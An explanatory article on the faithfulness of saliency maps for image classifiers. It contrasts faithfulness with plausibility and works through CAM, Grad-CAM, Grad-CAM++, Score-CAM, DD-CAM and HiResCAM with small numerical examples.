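# Faithfulness of saliency maps for image classifiers

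## What a saliency map claims and what would make it faithful

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image that scores each pixel or region by its importance to a classifier's output. Engineers and doctors use these maps to find out which part of a photograph or scan led a neural network to its answer. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph "Siberian husky" and the heatmap covers the dog in red, people may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the network's answer was based on the dog.

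Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute". The heatmaps look essentially the same, so the warm colours over the dog explain the husky label no better than the flute label. Rudin adds that researchers who demonstrate a new method tend to print only the map for the correct label, which prevents readers from making this comparison.

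Even so, the husky map may well be right. One way to test whether the dog's pixels produced the husky score is to erase the dog. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this test on a photograph with more than one dog, which a network labelled "Samoyed" with 70.63% probability. Erasing the Samoyed reduced the probability to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog had no effect. This result gives some reason to believe a map that marks the Samoyed but not the other dog, at least for this photograph and this way of erasing.

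### Inside the classifier

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of pixel values (a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them) and its output is one raw score per class, the logit. A last step called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Softmax divides by a sum over all classes, so the probability of "husky" can rise because the husky logit rose or because a rival breed's logit fell. A map computed for the logit can therefore differ from one computed for the probability.

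An image classifier computes its logits from the pixels through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, most layers slide small grids of learned weights, called filters, across their input and record how well each filter matches the local pattern at each position. Each filter produces one channel, and the channel's grid of activations for a given image is its feature map. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as an ear or a wheel. The feature maps also get smaller in later layers. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the last ones are often only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a large block of the picture.

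The input gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes weight adjustments during training, can also compute all 150,528 of these derivatives in a single backward pass.

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, define a saliency method as an algorithm that takes a network, an input and a label, and returns one number for each coordinate of the input. The definition does not require these numbers to be right. Most saliency methods work after training ("post hoc") and do not change the network. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that such post hoc explanations may not follow the model's true rationale.

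### Faithful and plausible

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it marks the regions that influence the model's output, and no others. This wording is close to that of *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast MRI scans. A map is plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, regardless of what the model used.

The distinction owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who were writing about language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. This is a stricter requirement than the definition above, and it is hard for a heatmap to meet because a heatmap shows only locations. The narrower definition has the advantage of being testable by changing regions of the image and observing the output.

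Two of their points apply unchanged to images. First, people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would have to know already how the model reached its answer, and then they would not need the explanation. Asking radiologists whether a heatmap looks sensible therefore measures plausibility. A localisation score, which measures how much of a map falls inside a human-drawn outline of the object, also measures plausibility, because the classifier may not have relied on what the annotator outlined. Second, faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses some information, so there will always be counterexamples, and it is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

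How plausible a saliency map looks to a person does not determine whether it is faithful to the model. A heatmap may highlight a tumour even though, as Poolpol and colleagues warn, altering the highlighted region barely changes the prediction. A doctor would approve of that map, but it would be wrong about the model. A faithful map can also look implausible if the classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but is not the object. For example, photographs of skin lesions can contain markers and dark borders, and a classifier may learn to use them. If it relies on a marker, a faithful map will highlight the marker, and a doctor will find the map absurd even though the fault lies with the classifier.

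In the second case, developers may be tempted to repair the map. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested what happens when they do. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts, including a square in the upper left corner whose colour correlated with the class. When they randomised the colours, an ordinarily trained network lost more accuracy the stronger the shortcut had been, so it was evidently using the shortcuts. The researchers then added training penalties that push the network's saliency maps onto the garment. On average, these penalties raised the maps' plausibility, measured as the importance that fell on the object, by up to 14 percentage points. Accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points, so the network had mostly learned to produce better-looking maps. Training it on views that contained only the garment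 raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points.

### What "influences the output" can mean

The definition of faithfulness uses the word "influence", which can mean several things. A toy classifier for two-pixel images shows how these meanings differ. Its score is the larger of the two pixel values, s = max(a, b). The image has a = 10 and b = 8, so the score is 10. Removing a pixel means setting it to 0.

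If influence means the effect of a tiny change, the gradient measures it. A slight increase in a raises the score by the same amount, while a slight increase in b has no effect. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) objects that a sensitivity shows how to alter an image so that it belongs more or less to a class, whereas people usually want to know which parts of the image make it belong to that class now.

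Removal gives different numbers. Without a the score falls to 8, a loss of 2. Without b it stays at 10.

A third reading is to keep a single pixel, remove everything else, and ask whether that pixel is enough to produce the score. Pixel a alone yields the full 10, but b alone still yields 8, even though it has no importance under the other two readings.

A saliency map can also be read as dividing the score among the pixels, but methods differ in how they divide it. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixel values, a = 10 and b = 8. The Shapley value from game theory, which *Shap-CAM* (2022) applies to images, gives each pixel the average of what it adds to every possible group of other pixels. Pixel a adds 10 to an empty image and 2 when b is already there, so it receives 6. Pixel b adds 8 or 0, so it receives 4. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduces Integrated Gradients,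 which accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image, here two zeros, to the actual image. Pixel a is the larger one all along that line, so it receives all 10. Under both methods, the credits add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, a property called completeness.

| Reading of importance | Pixel a (value 10) | Pixel b (value 8) |
|---|---|---|
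| Effect of a tiny change (gradient) | 1 | 0 |
| Score lost when the pixel goes | 2 | 0 |
| Score from the pixel alone | 10 | 8 |
| Share of the score (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the score (Integrated Gradients) | 10 | 0 |

Three rows of the table imply that a faithful map should not mark b, and two imply that it should. No further fact about this classifier could settle the disagreement, because we already have its whole formula. If b is also 10, removing either pixel alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both eliminates it, so a test that removes one pixel at a time would find no important pixels in the image.

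These differences arise from the max. Most of them vanish for a linear score such as 3a + 2b with a baseline of zero. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that occlusion (covering one feature at a time), the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients all produce exact Shapley values in that case. The proof does not cover deep networks, because they are not linear.

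### The same disagreement in real photographs

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for images with several regions that were each enough for VGG, a convolutional network from 2014, to classify the image. They divided each ImageNet validation photograph into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence when the rest of the image was blanked out or heavily blurred. In one photograph of a goldfinch, several different regions each sufficed for a confident "goldfinch". But when sets could not share patches, the three search procedures found only one set in 79% to 87% of images. The widest search found two or more in about 18%. A search can miss sets, so the true share may be higher, but these results suggest that, for this network, a single map omits something important in perhaps one photograph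 out of five.

Sufficiency differs from the other readings far more often. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call a minimal set of pixels sufficient if the network still gives the original label when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking the set changes the label. Across three networks and three datasets, their sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image. Sets that were sufficient and necessary and also reproduced the original confidence covered about 53%. A heatmap that highlights a small spot and one that highlights half the image could therefore both be correct for the same network, if the first shows a sufficient set and the second shows a set that meets all three conditions.

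Sufficient sets can also be fragile. The network ResNet50 correctly labels one of Kelly and Chockler's photographs "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of its pixels is enough to produce that label. Uncovering at most twenty more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt, and uncovering the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug".

Gupta and colleagues found a worse problem with sufficiency. They took a picture of a bird, for which a network gave the label "frog" a probability of at most one in 100,000, and searched for a mask that would favour "frog". When they restored the picture's pixels in the order given by that mask, the frog probability averaged about 0.71. The visible pixels all came from the bird picture, but the pattern of grey pixels around them had changed, and that pattern can itself carry a signal. Showing that the highlighted pixels suffice for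 a label is therefore weak evidence unless it is also shown that the same method fails to find equally strong support for a label the network rejects. They call this second requirement soundness.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness has no single correct reading, so a better theory would not find one. On their account, faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. It demands that an explanation be accurate about the model, but a list of importance scores does not specify what about the model it should describe accurately. It could mean that the output depends on the top features, that the top features are sufficient for the output, or that the importance scores predict how far the model's score will move.

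They support this with a constructed model that has four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. An explanation that assigns the features those values perfectly predicts the effect of each single removal, but keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1. A second explanation ranks features two and three highest, and keeping only that pair leaves a score of 7. A third ranks features three and four highest, and removing both lowers the score by 19, more than removing the top pair of either other explanation. Each explanation is best by one criterion and beaten on another, even though the example involves no measurement error.

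### Who relies on the maps

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criterion has to be chosen according to how the saliency map will be used, so it matters who is looking at it. In a user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps noticed the highlighted features more and suggested that those features were important for the classification.

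A clinician may consult a map to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the map is unfaithful, the clinician trusts the diagnosis on the wrong grounds, and people are less likely to object when the map is more plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

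A developer, by contrast, wants to know which cue led the network to a wrong answer, and an unfaithful map leads the developer to fix the wrong thing. How the map defines importance also affects the repair. Suppose a watermark and a background are each enough to produce the wrong label, like the two pixels of value 10. A map that tests each cue by removing it alone would mark neither, because the other would still produce the label. A map of one sufficient region might show only the watermark. If the developer then removed the watermarks from the data, the network would still make the same mistake because of the background.

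## How CAM, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM turn feature maps into a heatmap

CAM, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM each produce a heatmap by multiplying feature maps, usually from the last convolutional layer, by weights and adding them together. The result is then enlarged and laid over the photograph. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. CAM, the oldest, is the easiest to justify because it takes its weights directly from the classifier.

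### CAM

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM (class activation mapping) for networks in which global average pooling and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average over all cells. The linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages, plus a constant called the bias. During training, the network learns one weight for each pair of feature map and class.

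Let A_k(i,j) be the activation of feature map k at cell (i,j), and let Z be the number of cells. Let w_k be the weight that connects feature map k to class c, and b the bias. The logit is then

z_c = Σ_k w_k · [(1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i,j)] + b

The order of addition makes no difference, so the sum over cells can move to the front:

z_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij [Σ_k w_k A_k(i,j)] + b

The expression in square brackets has one value for each cell, and this grid of values is the CAM map. The logit therefore equals the mean of the map plus the bias.

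Two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells are enough to check this. The first has a 4 in the top left cell, the second has a 2 in the bottom right cell, and every other cell is 0. The weights are 1 and 2, and the bias is 0. With a semicolon between rows, the map is

1 × [4, 0; 0, 0] + 2 × [0, 0; 0, 2] = [4, 0; 0, 4]

and its mean is 2. The network takes the other route to the same number. It averages the feature maps first, which gives 1 and 0.5, and then computes 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum and set the bias to 0, so in their notation the logit is the sum of the map. The picture is the same.)

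This identity is an unusually good reason to consider CAM faithful. Setting all the feature maps to zero at the top left cell lowers the logit by exactly 4/4 = 1, and doing the same at the bottom right cell lowers it by the other 1. The logit is a linear function of the activations, so removal, Shapley values and the gradient multiplied by the activation all give each cell the same contribution.

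Many networks do not end in this way. VGG has several fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, and in those layers every output depends on every input. To use CAM on VGG, Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with pooling and a single linear layer, then trained the result further. The new network's first guess was wrong for 33.4% of ImageNet photographs, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, an older network, the error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. The map also describes the rebuilt network, which may rely on different cues from the original. For anyone who wants to explain the original VGG, this is a bigger problem than the lost accuracy.

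### From a coarse grid to pixels

CAM's attribution is exact for cells of the last feature maps, but people read a heatmap as describing pixels. Converting cells to pixels takes two steps, and both lose precision.

The first is enlargement. The rebuilt VGG has a grid of 14 by 14 cells for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software usually fills in the values by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest cells. This interpolation produces the smooth blobs typical of these maps, so a blob's outline does not show where the network's evidence begins and ends at any scale finer than a cell.

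The second assumption is that a cell describes the block of pixels beneath it, but its value can also depend on pixels far outside that block. Each output of the first layer depends on a square of 3 by 3 pixels. Each output of the second layer depends on 3 by 3 outputs of the first, which together depend on 5 by 5 pixels. The square keeps growing with depth, and it grows faster after each of VGG's pooling layers, which halve the width and height of the grid. In the rebuilt VGG, which has fourteen convolutional layers with four pooling layers among them, the square reaches 228 pixels on a side, slightly wider than the whole photograph. Pixels near the centre of the square tend to have the most influence, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. A red patch over a dog's ear means that the cell above the ear has a high value, but that value may depend partly on a collar or a lawn a hundred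 pixels away.

Zhou and colleagues removed convolutional layers from some networks to obtain a finer grid. To test the maps, they drew a box around the hottest region and compared it with a human-drawn one. With five guesses at the class, GoogLeNet failed this test on 49.3% of photographs with its 7-by-7 grid and on 43.0% with a 14-by-14 grid. These scores measure localisation, so they show only that the finer grid made the maps more plausible.

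### Grad-CAM

To avoid rebuilding the network, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the linear layer's weights with gradients. Grad-CAM runs the photograph through the network once and then uses backpropagation to find the derivative of the chosen class's logit with respect to every cell of every feature map. The weight of a feature map is the average of its derivatives:

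a_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂z_c/∂A_k(i,j)

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

map(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k a_k A_k(i,j))

Apart from that last step, Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM whenever the network ends the way CAM requires. Raising one cell of feature map k by a small amount raises the map's average by 1/Z of that amount, which changes the logit by w_k/Z times that amount. This derivative is the same at every cell, so averaging leaves it unchanged and a_k = w_k/Z. The Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by Z, the number of cells. In the example above, the weights become 1/4 and 2/4 and the map becomes [1, 0; 0, 1]. The factor of four disappears when software rescales the map to fit a colour scale.

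The exact relationship between the heatmap and the logit does not carry over to other networks. VGG's fully connected layers have a separate weight for each cell, so an ear in the top left corner can affect the logit differently from an ear in the bottom right. The derivatives therefore vary across a feature map, and Grad-CAM averages them, losing variation that a later method, HiResCAM, keeps. The derivatives also describe only the effect of tiny changes, as in the example of the larger of two pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore call the weight a "partial linearization" of the layers above the feature maps. No general theorem guarantees that the mean of a Grad-CAM map equals the logit, or that zeroing a cell lowers the logit by the amount shown.

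Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and the choice affects the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one as a compromise, because fully connected layers discard position, while early convolutional layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share. When they applied Grad-CAM to shallower layers of VGG and AlexNet, the heatmap for "tiger cat" became steadily worse at picking out the cat. They judged this by eye, so the recommendation rests mostly on how plausible the heatmaps look.

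Grad-CAM can help researchers discover that a classifier has learned a bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs from a search engine. Its maps marked faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it had learned a gender stereotype. The researchers rebalanced the photographs and trained a second network, whose maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The second network also did better on a balanced test set. This improvement is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the new maps, because it doesn't depend on trusting a heatmap.

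### Rectification and the colour scale

Selvaraju and colleagues used rectification (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, because they wanted to show only what counts in favour of the class. They suspected that negative regions mostly belong to other objects in the photograph. Without this step, their localisation error rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

Rectification makes the map less faithful by removing evidence against the class. Suppose the second weight in the example were −2. The map would be [4, 0; 0, −4], and both its mean and the logit would be 0 because the evidence for and against the class cancels out. The rectified map, [4, 0; 0, 0], correctly shows that the top left corner supports the class, but not that the bottom right corner counts equally strongly against it. The logit equals the mean of the unrectified map, not the rectified one.

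Software also rescales each map separately, commonly so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The hottest region is then fully red even if the evidence was weak, and two heatmaps with the same colours may come from very different logits. This is one reason a map can look convincing even for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) points out a further problem, which affects even the original CAM. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Suppose we subtract 2 from the weight of the example's first feature map for every class. For any given photograph, all the logits fall by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. But the weight for the class in question is now −1 and its map is [−4, 0; 0, 4], which becomes [0, 0; 0, 4] after rectification, so the top left corner disappears from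 the heatmap.

How much this matters depends on what the map is supposed to explain. Both maps explain the logit correctly (before rectification), because the logit did change from 2 to 0. Neither explains the probability better than the other. Subtracting the map for a rival class removes the ambiguity, because the shift affects both classes' maps equally. The mean of the difference map, plus the difference between the two classes' biases, is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The difference map explains why the network preferred, for example, "husky" to "malamute", which is often what a developer wants to know.

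Oh and Noh add a second set of output layers, train them to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and compute the heatmap from these new outputs. The new maps scored better on most of their masking tests, but plain CAM did worse on VGG-16 with photographs of cars, where the average loss of confidence grew from 31% to 44%. The objection in principle to the rebuilt VGG also applies here, because the original layers still choose the label while the new ones produce the heatmap.

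### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM gives a feature map more weight when the pattern it detects covers more cells. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells are active. The activation and derivative are both 1 in active cells and 0 in the others. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average derivative, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the largest region appears 7.5 times as strongly as the smallest. If the regions are three dogs, or three parts of one dog, the two smaller ones fade from the heatmap.

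Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives:

w_k = Σ_ij α_k(i,j) · max(0, ∂Y/∂A_k(i,j))

Here Y is the class score, and the coefficient α can differ from cell to cell. In the illustration, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set α to 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 on the active cells of the three maps. Each map then has weight 1, so all the dogs appear equally bright.

The method itself uses another formula for α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from CAM's expression for the class score, substitute the new weights, differentiate twice and solve for α. The answer contains second and third derivatives, which sound expensive, but these become simple if Y is the exponential of the logit and the network's remaining layers are linear or ReLU layers. Write g for the derivative of the logit at a cell and T_k for the sum of all activations in feature map k. The second derivative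 of Y is then Y·g² and the third is Y·g³, and after cancelling common factors the coefficient is

α_k(i,j) = 1 / (2 + g·T_k)

One backward pass is therefore enough, as with Grad-CAM. The factor Y left in the weights is the same for every feature map, so it doesn't change how the heatmap looks.

Applying this formula to the illustration gives weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The largest region is now 1.8 times as strong as the smallest, instead of 7.5 times. This is much closer to the intended result, but the regions are still not equally bright, as they are in the illustration.

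In a network with CAM's ending, CAM shows regions in exact proportion to their contributions to the logit, but Grad-CAM++ produces a different map. It changes a positive weight w_k to w_k/(2 + w_k F_k), where F_k is the feature map's average, and sets a negative weight to zero. Suppose the first feature map in the earlier example had an 8 where it has a 4. The two corners would contribute 2 and 1 to the logit, and CAM would show them as 8 and 4. Grad-CAM++ would show them as 2 and 1.33, making the weaker region brighter relative to the stronger one. This helps a person find every dog in the photograph but misstates how much each region contributed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues rightly call their method a generalisation of Grad-CAM only "loosely", since the two coincide only if every α equals 1/Z and no derivative is negative.

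### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Score-CAM* (2020), dropped gradients altogether. They had two complaints about them.

One problem with gradients is that some functions inside a network saturate, or flatten out, and there the gradient is close to zero however much the input matters. The sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, returns 0.99995 for an input of 10 and has a slope there of only about 0.00005, yet setting that input to zero would halve the output. Grad-CAM avoids the most obvious case by using the gradient of the logit instead of the softmax probability, but saturation can also occur in the layers between the feature maps and the logit. For example, a ReLU unit has a slope of exactly zero whenever its input is negative.

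The other complaint, which Wang and colleagues call "false confidence", is that a feature map with a higher Grad-CAM weight can raise the class score less. They took three feature maps that Grad-CAM had weighted 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, used each as a mask on the photograph, and measured how much the visible part raised the class score above a blank image's. The map with the highest weight, which covered an animal's head, raised the score least.

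This is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it appears, because Grad-CAM multiplies each weight by the feature map's activations, and a map with a high weight and faint activations contributes little to the heatmap. Weight and contribution also differ in the 2-by-2 example, even though the CAM heatmap there is exact. The second feature map has twice the weight of the first but contributes the same amount to the logit. Also, a mask tests whether a region can raise the score by itself, which a gradient does not measure, so the two can disagree without either being wrong.

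Score-CAM bases its weights on what each region can do by itself:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph.
3. Rescale each enlarged map to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range.
4. Multiply the photograph by each rescaled map, pixel by pixel. Regions where the feature map is high stay visible and the others fade towards a blank image.
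5. Run the network on each masked photograph and record the score for the chosen class, minus the score for the blank image.
6. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax over the channels.
7. Add up the original feature maps with these weights, rectify the sum and enlarge it.

Step 3 removes differences in strength between feature maps. Two channels whose patterns have the same shape produce the same mask, and so receive the same weight, even if one barely responds to the photograph and the other responds strongly. Step 7 restores the difference in strength by using the original activations.

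Step 5 is slow because it needs one forward pass through the network for every channel. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet50. In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) found that Score-CAM took about 70 times as long as Grad-CAM on three networks with CAM's ending, and about 110 times as long on three versions of VGG.

### What the softmax does to the weights

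Step 6 looks like bookkeeping, a way to make the weights add up to 1. It changes the method considerably. If s_k is the class score for the photograph masked with feature map k, and s_0 is the score for the blank image, the weight is

a_k = exp(s_k − s_0) / Σ_m exp(s_m − s_0) = exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m)

Subtracting the blank image's score in step 5 has no effect on the result, because the factor exp(−s_0) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels out. The weights are also always positive, so a feature map whose region lowers the score below that of a blank image still adds to the heatmap, only with a smaller weight. Most networks apply a ReLU to their feature maps, so the activations are never negative either, and the rectification in step 7 changes nothing.

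How much the weights can differ after the softmax also depends on the kind of score used. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no weight can be more than e ≈ 2.72 times another. If two masked photographs give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their weights are 0.69 and 0.31, although the first region supported the class nine times as strongly. The compression is worse for an unlikely class: if no masked photograph gives it a probability above 0.01, all the weights lie within about 1% of one another, and the heatmap is nearly the average of the feature maps. All such classes would get nearly the same heatmap, so it would not explain the score of any particular one.

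Logits have no upper limit, so with them the softmax can instead concentrate nearly all the weight on one channel. A difference of 7 between two logits makes one weight more than a thousand times the other. If one of 512 masked photographs gives a logit of 15 and all the others give 5, that one channel gets 98% of the total weight. The heatmap then looks almost the same as that channel's feature map, even though the other 511 regions also supported the class.

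Wang and colleagues do not make clear which of these they mean. They define the network's output as a probability distribution, but a comment in their algorithm describes the class score as a logit, and the algorithm applies the softmax over channels. In the text, they say they use a "post-softmax value" as the weight and contrast it with the logit. That phrase would most naturally mean the ordinary class probability, with no softmax over channels. The versions give very different weights. In the table, the first masked photograph has a probability of 0.9 and a logit of 12, the second has a probability of 0.1 and a logit of 5, and each weight is a share of the total.

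| How the score becomes a weight | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability, no softmax over channels | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Softmax over channels, applied to probabilities | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Softmax over channels, applied to logits | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Logit, no softmax of either kind | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues reject using raw logits as weights. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, raw logits made the map for "tiger cat" highlight both animals, whereas the post-softmax version highlighted the cat. In another photograph, the network gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 49.6% and "tiger cat" only 0.2%, yet Score-CAM still marked a separate region for each. Plain class probabilities could easily produce that result, because a mask that hides the dog may raise the cat's probability many times over. A softmax over probabilities would reduce the contrast, though rescaling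 the colours could restore some of it.

Later descriptions do not settle how Score-CAM computes its channel weights. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) gives a formula with a softmax over channels, but subtracts the score of the original photograph where Wang and colleagues subtract that of the blank image. This difference has no effect on the weights, because a softmax cancels any constant subtracted from every channel's score. Oh and Noh also subtract the original photograph's score, use logits, and mention only that a normalisation follows. If that normalisation were division by the total, the choice of constant would matter a great deal, because masking usually lowers the score and most of the differences would be negative.

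The ambiguity about how Score-CAM turns scores into weights extends to software. The official code's description, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists six other implementations for various programming frameworks. A user of a TensorFlow implementation reported on GitHub that every feature map had received the same weight, and traced this to a line that applied a softmax to each prediction separately. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so if the user's model had only one output, the scores could not have affected the weights, and the heatmap would have been a plain sum of feature maps. Anyone who relies on a Score-CAM map, or on the favourable benchmark results that Wang and colleagues report, needs to check in the code how the scores became weights.

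### Later variants and DD-CAM

Many later methods change one step of these procedures. Pham describes SS-CAM, which adds smoothing to Score-CAM to reduce noise, and IS-CAM, which combines Score-CAM with the idea behind Integrated Gradients. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score falls when that map is set to zero. Recipro-CAM keeps a single cell of the feature maps, blanks out all the others, and uses the resulting class score as that cell's value in the heatmap. It needs one partial pass per cell, or 49 for a 7-by-7 grid, while Score-CAM would need hundreds or thousands of full passes.

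Some variants are the same method on common networks. XGrad-CAM weights the derivatives by the activations when averaging them, while Grad-CAM weights them equally. In a network with the ending that CAM requires, the derivatives are the same at every cell, so the two averages are equal. ResNet50 has this ending, and in Oh and Noh's tests the two methods' scores on it were identical to two decimal places for both bird and car photographs.

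All the methods so far add up every feature map, including hundreds that may have had little to do with the label. Khadka and colleagues think this clutters the heatmap. Their method, DD-CAM, first looks for a small set of feature maps that is enough for the network to give the same label when all the others are set to zero. The set must be "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one member changes the label. DD-CAM thus looks for the same kind of sufficiency in the network's last layer that Kelly and Chockler looked for among pixels.

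Testing every possible set would take far too long, so DD-CAM searches with delta debugging, which programmers use to find the part of an input that makes a program crash. Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight feature maps, of which only maps 2 and 4 are necessary. Delta debugging first splits the eight into halves. Zeroing maps 1 to 4 changes the label, but zeroing maps 5 to 8 does not, so it discards the second half. It then splits the rest into {1, 2} and {3, 4} but can discard neither, since each contains a necessary map. So it tests the four maps one by one. It discards map 1, starts again with the remaining three, and eventually discards map 3. Maps 2 and 4 are left, and zeroing either changes the label.

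Each surviving map is weighted by how much the logit falls when that map alone is set to zero, divided by the total of these falls. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, enlarged to the size of the input image.

For networks with CAM's ending, where feature maps contribute to the logits independently of one another, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each map only once, in order. They state that this also guarantees a 1-minimal set, but a small example suggests otherwise. Suppose three feature maps contribute 4, 3 and −5 to the lead of one class over the only other class, so the lead is 2. Zeroing the first map would make the lead −2 and zeroing the second would make it −1, so the procedure keeps both. Zeroing the third raises the lead to 7, so the procedure discards that map and stops. Either of the two remaining maps would now be enough on its own to keep the first class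 ahead. The shortcut fails here because the third map, which counted against the first class, was still present when the procedure tested the other two. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing more would restore the guarantee.

Even with the full search, a 1-minimal set may not be the smallest possible or the only one. Testing the feature maps in a different order can produce a different set, and DD-CAM shows whichever it finds. The method also requires only that the predicted label stay the same, so the network's confidence in that label can fall a long way. The feature maps in the set are sufficient to keep the label, but the pixels highlighted in the heatmap may not be, because each map can depend on pixels across most of the photograph, including many that the heatmap doesn't highlight.

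Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other CAM-type methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks, and DD-CAM came first in 15 of 18 comparisons. Its advantage over Grad-CAM was small on networks with the final layers that CAM requires. When these networks were given only the highlighted part of the photograph, their confidence fell by an average of 13.9% with DD-CAM and 15.3% with Grad-CAM. The gap was much larger for vision transformers, which divide the photograph into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. DD-CAM treats each patch in a transformer as it treats a feature map in other networks. Confidence fell by an average of 8.3% with DD-CAM and 78.5% with Grad-CAM, which computes its weights by averaging derivatives over a grid that transformers do not have in the same form. DD-CAM took slightly less time than Score-CAM on networks with the final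 layers that CAM requires, 50% more on VGG, and less than half as much on transformers.

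## Why CAM-type maps can highlight regions the classifier never uses

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM multiply every cell of a feature map by the same weight, but the layers that follow may not use every cell. A strong activation in a cell they don't use still appears in the heatmap, because it gets the same weight as the cells that affect the logit.

This error can occur even with a 2 by 2 feature map. If the map is [1, 0; 0, 3] and the next layer computes the logit from the top row alone, with a weight of 2 per cell, the logit is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2. The derivatives are [2, 2; 0, 0]. Grad-CAM weights a feature map by its average derivative, which is 1 here, so the heatmap is also [1, 0; 0, 3]. Its peak is in the bottom right corner, but changing the activation there from 3 to 0, or to 300, would leave the logit at 2.

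Averaging can also hide evidence. Suppose the next layer gives the bottom row a weight of −2 per cell instead of 0. The logit falls to −4, so both rows matter, but the derivatives now average 0 and the heatmap is blank.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed a remedy. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the feature maps:

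map(i,j) = Σ_k A_k(i,j) · ∂z_c/∂A_k(i,j)

In the first example this gives [1 × 2, 0 × 2; 0 × 0, 3 × 0] = [2, 0; 0, 0]. The peak is now in the top left corner, and the map's values add up to the logit.

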